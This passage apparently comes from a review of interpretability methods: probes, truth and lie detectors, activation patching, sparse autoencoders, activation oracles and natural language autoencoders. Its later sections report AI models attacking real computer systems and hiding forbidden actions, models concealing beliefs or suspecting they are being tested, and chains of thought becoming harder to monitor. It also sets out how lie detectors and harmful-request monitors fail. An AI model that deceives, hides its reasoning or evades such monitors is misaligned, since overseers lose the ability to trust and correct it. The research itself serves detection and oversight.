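Here w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5, then w · h + b = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe works if true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

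The linear representation hypothesis explains why such a simple formula might be enough. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it as a sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each concept in the input contributes its own list of numbers to the network's representation. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example, in which the difference between the representations of "men" and "women" is about the same as the difference between those of "king" and "queen".

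*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all are. A successful probe supports only the weak version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the hypothesis, as usually stated, could be proved wrong. It argues that such a claim needs to specify the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the data.

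### What high accuracy does not show

A probe has adjustable weights of its own, so it may learn a task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising the label of each word.

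selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of units was about as accurate on the real task, but its selectivity was only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. This second probe could learn almost any labelling, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word the same label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. Researchers still use controls, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to test whether a probe reads more than a state's position in the chain of thought.

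Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the information. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. Similarly, networks trained on Waterbirds had good bird features, but the background often outweighed them. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on its activations.

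### The search for a truth direction

A language model can output a falsehood even when its activations contain information about the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find this information without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two answers, p and q, are consistent and confident, by minimising

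(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give 0.25, because they are not confident.

The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When the prompt contained questions with wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%.

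Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes fail in very basic ways. They trained probes on labelled statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer. Accuracy in one layer was 82% on scientific facts but only 37%, worse than guessing, on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 57%.

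The method without labels did no better than chance on their data, at 50 to 57%. It had usually learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. A probe that gives every plain sentence a probability near 1 and every negated one near 0 is consistent and confident, even though its outputs don't depend on whether the sentences are true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got better results by using simpler statements and choosing training data more carefully. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer, as did using a larger model.

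They also checked that the probes were not just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely next word is "France", which makes the sentence false. On datasets where truth and likelihood conflict like this, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. However, the statements were all uncontroversial, so the original probes could still have been detecting what is commonly believed.

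Part of the disagreement may come from which layer a probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used plain statements to train a probe on each layer of a model. The probes on layers 4 to 10 classified plain statements almost perfectly but got almost every negated statement wrong. Those on the middle layers classified both kinds well. The choice of layer cannot be the full explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read late layers.

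### Probes that track something other than truth

More than one rule can fit a probe's training data, as with an image classifier. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. But the lies on all three topics followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

A detector can also learn which model wrote a text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested a detector of deliberate underperformance that used numerical summaries of a model's text, not its activations. The detector caught 89% of cases when the test mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

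In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. The table gives AUROC results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

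| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe: plain statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

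The scores in the first column of results are misleadingly high. Every true answer followed an ordinary prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting which prompt came first. Placing both kinds of answer after the character prompt removed that cue.

The last column suggests that several probes had learned to detect obedience rather than truth. In one example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Scores near 0.1 mean that the probes nearly always ranked the answer that followed the instruction above the true one. Training usually teaches models to be honest, so truth and obedience normally go together.

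Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, but other correlates of truth probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

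### Representations that change with the setting

A probe can also fail because the network represents the property differently in a new setting. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but hardly at all on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

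The developers' later training seems to have contributed. Probes trained on the other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies for the version of Llama 70B that had only learned to predict text, compared with 0.62 for the chat version.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction existed even though training on narrower sets had not revealed it. This weakens the conclusion of *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which inferred that different tasks use different directions because probes failed to transfer and the angles between them were large. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles are a poor guide. The activations they studied varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two probes that differ only in the other dimensions give nearly the same answers. A similarity measure that accounted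 for this explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle.

Probes trained on a different task sometimes do better than probes trained on the target task. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts did better on a collection of exam questions than probes trained on those questions.

Representations can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, identified a factuality direction in Gemma 3 and then replayed conversations to the model, including one about whether it was conscious. As the conversation went on, the direction began to rank non-factual answers above factual ones for questions on that topic, though it still worked for basic science questions. The researchers had identified the direction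 partly from prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so simple instruction-following is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The direction may have tracked what the model would assert in its current role. The model may still have held information about the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe scored at least 0.9 on the same version of Gemma while it played characters, though they tested single questions, not long conversations.

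### Labels that mean something else

Sometimes the label changes meaning, as in concept shift. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a true statement in this dataset as a lie because it violates what the user expects, whereas von Klinski and colleagues would count the false statement as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary types of truth, well below chance, as one would expect if "lie" meant nearly the opposite in the training data.

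Truth is also an imperfect measure of honesty. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Even a perfect detector of falsehoods could miss this kind of deception.

Researchers often test lie detectors on models fine-tuned to say false things, but such a model may come to represent the falsehood as true or just learn a fixed response, and in either case its answer isn't a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that existing models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they trained 13 new ones that stated the hidden belief in their chain of thought. One model treated the user as a woman by using feminine French word forms, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

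They compared two probes on lies that came from prompts and lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

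The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the cut-off for classifying an answer as a lie no longer worked. Cut-offs are easy to get wrong. An earlier study had reported that this kind of probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the study's code set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

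A language model that read the chains of thought scored highest on the trained lies, at 0.82. This comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected models that revealed their beliefs in those chains.

More complex detectors also perform worse on new kinds of lie. Whole models that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognise their own lies reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends choosing separate probes for the kinds of deception an organisation is most worried about, which helps only if the organisation can anticipate those kinds.

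### Probes in a deployed system

Probes require little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Google uses them in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Examples are easier to label for this task than for lie detection, because experts can label a request without deciding what the model believes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how prompt length affected the error rates. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long prompts often had close to a million.

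| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

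Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal in long prompts. If 100 tokens each score 10 and all others score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.001 in a prompt of a million. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage with a high score. This is probably why the linear probe that used the highest moving average flagged so many harmless prompts.

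Training on long prompts almost eliminated the misses but cost 22 times as much. The design in the bottom row came close after training only on short prompts and conversations, so a better design can partly replace more varied data. This probe still missed 26% of the test conversations that gradually became harmful, even though its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. They add that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

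When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. The probe in the bottom row flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would produce about 7,000 false alarms and 91 correct flags. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a system that sends uncertain cases to a language model for a second check. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error on their test sets than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

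## Intervening on and decomposing internal activity

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so researchers also change some activations as the network runs and measure how the output changes. They can use the same method to check features that an algorithm has found without being told what to look for.

### Copying activations from one prompt into another

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, demonstrate it with two famous landmarks:

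1. Run the model on a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, which leads to the answer "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activations at one layer and one position with saved ones from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

Copying the activations at the word "Tower" in layer 20 led the model to answer that the Colosseum was in Paris, so those activations carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

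Most patches have a smaller effect, so researchers often track the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose "Paris" scores 4 points below "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt before the patch and 3.2 points above it afterwards. If "Paris" scores 5 points above "Rome" on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the patch has closed 7.2 points of the 9-point gap between the two prompts, or 80%.

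Activation patching can only locate the parts of a model that process what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Both landmark prompts are in English and ask for a city, so swapping their activations won't reveal which parts of the model handle English or the request for a city. A researcher could find the parts that handle the request by patching between prompts that contain "in the city of" and "in the country of".

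The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a normal prompt into an altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the altered prompt into the normal one tests whether the original activations were necessary. Restoring one component won't recover the answer if a second is also required, and breaking one won't change the answer if another can produce it alone. Some networks have backup components that become active only when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the usual component looked much less important than it was.

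Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on several places together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses in an idealised case where linear functions link the places and a cubic formula describes their joint effect on the output. Single patches cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this class of formulas when there are two places, and 71.4% when there are five. Running the missing combinations of interventions as well makes these effects detectable.

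### Othello-GPT

Interventions turned a suggestive probing result into strong evidence in a study of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of moves. It received only the names of squares, without the board or the rules, yet 99.99% of its predicted moves were legal. The researchers also trained a version on data that excluded all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on those games was 0.02%, which rules out simple memorisation of move sequences.

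Probes were then trained to read from the activations whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but such a probe might work out part of the board itself instead of reading it from the activations.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour for one disc. If the model used an internal board to predict moves, it should now predict those that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 such tests, its predictions differed from those moves by an average of 0.12 squares when the altered board could occur in a real game, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have been relying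 on memory of similar games.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler description of how the model represents the board. Because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, it represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were more than 99% accurate, and adding a single vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation. Earlier linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to classify discs as black or white, as a person naturally would.

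### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Researchers often patch a single direction in the space of activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can succeed even if the network never uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three units and the output

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally.

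| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of 1, after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch uses a difference in unit 1 to activate a dormant pathway through unit 2. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 never varies in normal use. The network normally passes the information through unit 3, which the patch does not change. The patch still looks perfect, because the output changes from 1 to 5.

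Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models, including on factual questions. They suggest removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching again. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, which is 0 for both inputs, so patching no longer changes the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some explanations most people would accept also count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The dispute is mostly about how common the problem is. The toy network shows that it can happen, and checking for it takes little effort.

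Knowing where a network stores a fact may also be of little help in changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to find the layers that mattered most for each of many facts, then edited the weights in different layers to replace those facts. Some layers were generally better to edit than others. Once the researchers accounted for this, the patching result for a particular fact explained at most a few per cent more of the variation in editing success.

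One explanation is that an edit can override a stored fact from elsewhere in the model without changing it. This would matter to anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that edits lasted better when they targeted the components that look facts up, rather than components that patching had picked out by their effect on the output. The edited models were also harder to retrain on the removed information. So locating components can help with editing, depending on what researchers locate and how they judge success.

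### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single features to whole algorithms. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. The intermediate sum is 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. If the intermediate sum in the first problem is replaced with 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher copies the activations thought to hold the intermediate sum from the network's run on the second problem into its run on the first, and checks whether the network also outputs 12. The network's score is the share of such swaps for which its output matches the algorithm's.

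This test requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, which researchers usually fit to data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be complicated enough. They also fitted flexible mappings to language models with random weights, which could not correctly complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The models still showed 100% agreement with the proposed algorithm for this task.

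The mapping itself had performed the computation, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network has not. Restricting the mapping to linear functions prevents this but assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and argue that such questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a good account should predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit the mapping. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is another sensible safeguard.

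### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only probe for or patch features they have thought of. Looking at each unit in turn could reveal unexpected features, but many units respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, would explain why.

For example, two units can represent three features if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

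- Feature A = (1, 0)
- Feature B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0). Measuring them along each direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. If B and C are active together, the activations are (−1, 0), and the readings for B and C are both 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active at the same time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learned such arrangements when their features were rare enough.

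Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Gorton and Lewis used to study adversarial examples, try to recover the features by exploiting this rarity. Researchers train an SAE on a large collection of a network's activations. Given a list of activations h, it computes how active each feature in its own, much longer list is, then uses these values to reconstruct h:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

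Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

(squared distance between h and the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part, the **reconstruction error**, penalises the SAE for losing information. Without the other part, the SAE could reconstruct h using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything.

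The second part of the loss, the **sparsity penalty**, is the sum of the feature activities multiplied by a constant λ. With λ = 0.1, two features with activities of 1 and 0.5 and a reconstruction error of 0.2 give a loss of 0.35. Ten features with activities of 0.4 each and an error of 0.05 give 0.45, so training pushes the SAE towards the description with fewer features. The directions must have a fixed length, or the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction. Many later SAEs limit the number of active features directly.

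This objective doesn't require the features to match human concepts or the concepts the network uses, and the penalty can even work against such a match. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found features that seemed to track whether a word begins with a certain letter but failed to respond to some words that do. An SAE with a feature for the word "short" can activate fewer features on that word by including "begins with S" in the feature's direction and leaving the general "begins with S" feature off.

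### Do SAE features beat simpler tools?

If SAEs find a network's real features, probes built from them should stay accurate on new kinds of data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets. They tested conditions where good features should help most, such as few training examples, wrong labels and rare categories. They also tested eight datasets under distribution shift, for example by translating the text into another language. The SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement in any condition.

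Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a clearer disadvantage in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of request, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and new kinds. A probe that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Linear probes also did worse when applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

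An SAE's list of features also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Two different lists can both be accurate, but neither can be treated as the complete set of features in the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar performance does not guarantee reproducible features.

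Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In the usual automatic test, a language model describes a feature from examples, and the score is how well that description predicts the feature's activity on other text. Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones. An untrained network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word that is easy to describe but reflects nothing the network learned in training.

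Later tests compared SAEs with partly or completely random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze some parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. When a probe could use five features, these versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested a completely random projection with a comparable number of active features. It did much worse than real SAEs on all six benchmarks, so the benchmarks do measure something. However, it scored 0.744 on one probing test, which could be mistaken for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE. A reader who didn't know this baseline would overrate any SAE that scored slightly higher.

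### Features that look alike

A description based on the inputs that activate a feature can be accurate but leave out what the feature does. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second turned out to be about the numerical codes for colours in web pages. When the model had to give the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

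The difference was visible in the later features that each one influenced. To test whether looking at these later features helps in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

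| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing on these deliberately hard cases, and the extra information helped only slightly. The test is small, with ten groups, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. It supports confirming a feature's role with an intervention before giving the feature a name that implies that role.

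### SAEs as tools for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher who already knows the concept and has labelled examples can train a probe directly, with no need to accept the SAE's losses. Someone who doesn't know what to look for has no labels, so a list of candidate features is useful even if it is incomplete and partly wrong. This explains the negative results well, since nearly all of them concern known concepts. It also means that a feature is only a hypothesis until someone has tested it in another way.

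A dictionary of learned features may not always be necessary for discovery. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the model's own units, which require no extra training. Detectors built from selected units usually recognised harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units were more useful for discovery, where they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

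### Translating activations into text

Another approach turns activations directly into words. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, which normally scores possible next words. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the layer-20 activations at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The method shows only single words, and a word that ranks highly in the middle of the network may not influence the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe newer versions that more reliably show the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

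An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, which it takes as part of its prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training tasks, such as answering questions about hidden instructions or the words next to the activation, all of which have known answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested oracles on unfamiliar tasks, including recovering a secret word from a model trained to conceal it.

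An oracle also has to generalise, and its failures can be hard to see. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, which may not report a concept that is present in the activations. The lack of a report is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence in its answers can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its own activations.

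Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions:

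quality = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The three autoencoders tested on Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the reconstruction has 30% of the error that always guessing the mean would give.

A description can produce a good reconstruction and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the reconstruction score compares lists of numbers and never checks the description's claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this objection. The descriptions made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training while the reconstructions improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text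 did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions for several nearby words were more likely to be true.

The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which the descriptions carried information other than what a human would read in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

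Claims about what a model is planning or suspects are harder to check than claims about a text, so the researchers looked for other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the descriptions of its activations suggested it was already planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

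In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anyone with access to the data could confirm this finding without trusting the descriptions.

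They also used the method to detect when the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Because nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, they checked whether the measure rose and fell as expected, and it fell when they made test scenarios more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

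In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining networks by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

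Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Safety work has become more urgent because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led them to do so. Reading a model's chain of thought may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

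The team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey says these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, though they can already help find problems that reading a model's outputs might miss.

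## Comparing the internal structure of networks with the same behaviour

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. One may reuse a single mechanism wherever a rule applies, while the other has a separate mechanism for each case. Testing their outputs cannot distinguish them, but the network with the single mechanism should be easier to adapt to a new task.

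Researchers disagree about which kind of network ordinary training produces. Many assume that performance improves because representations improve, and so expect larger networks to have better representations too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption representational optimism and argues that it may be false.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

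In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same world.

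Their mathematical argument starts from how often things occur together. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity between two items in such a network approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(both together) / (P(one) × P(other))]

Suppose cups appear in 10% of scenes, saucers in 5%, and both in 4%. Cups and saucers then appear together 8 times as often as the 0.5% expected if they were unrelated. If every scene has exactly one picture and one description, this ratio is the same for pictures and words, so a vision network and a language network should learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the proof applies only to an idealised world. Huh and colleagues also expect larger networks to converge more, because they are more likely to find the best representation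 and are more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

To test this, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

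score = (number of shared neighbours) / 10

With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01 out of 1. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, with scores of up to 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

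### What the networks have in common

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can inflate its similarity scores. With many units and few examples, some measures rate even unrelated activations as somewhat similar. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

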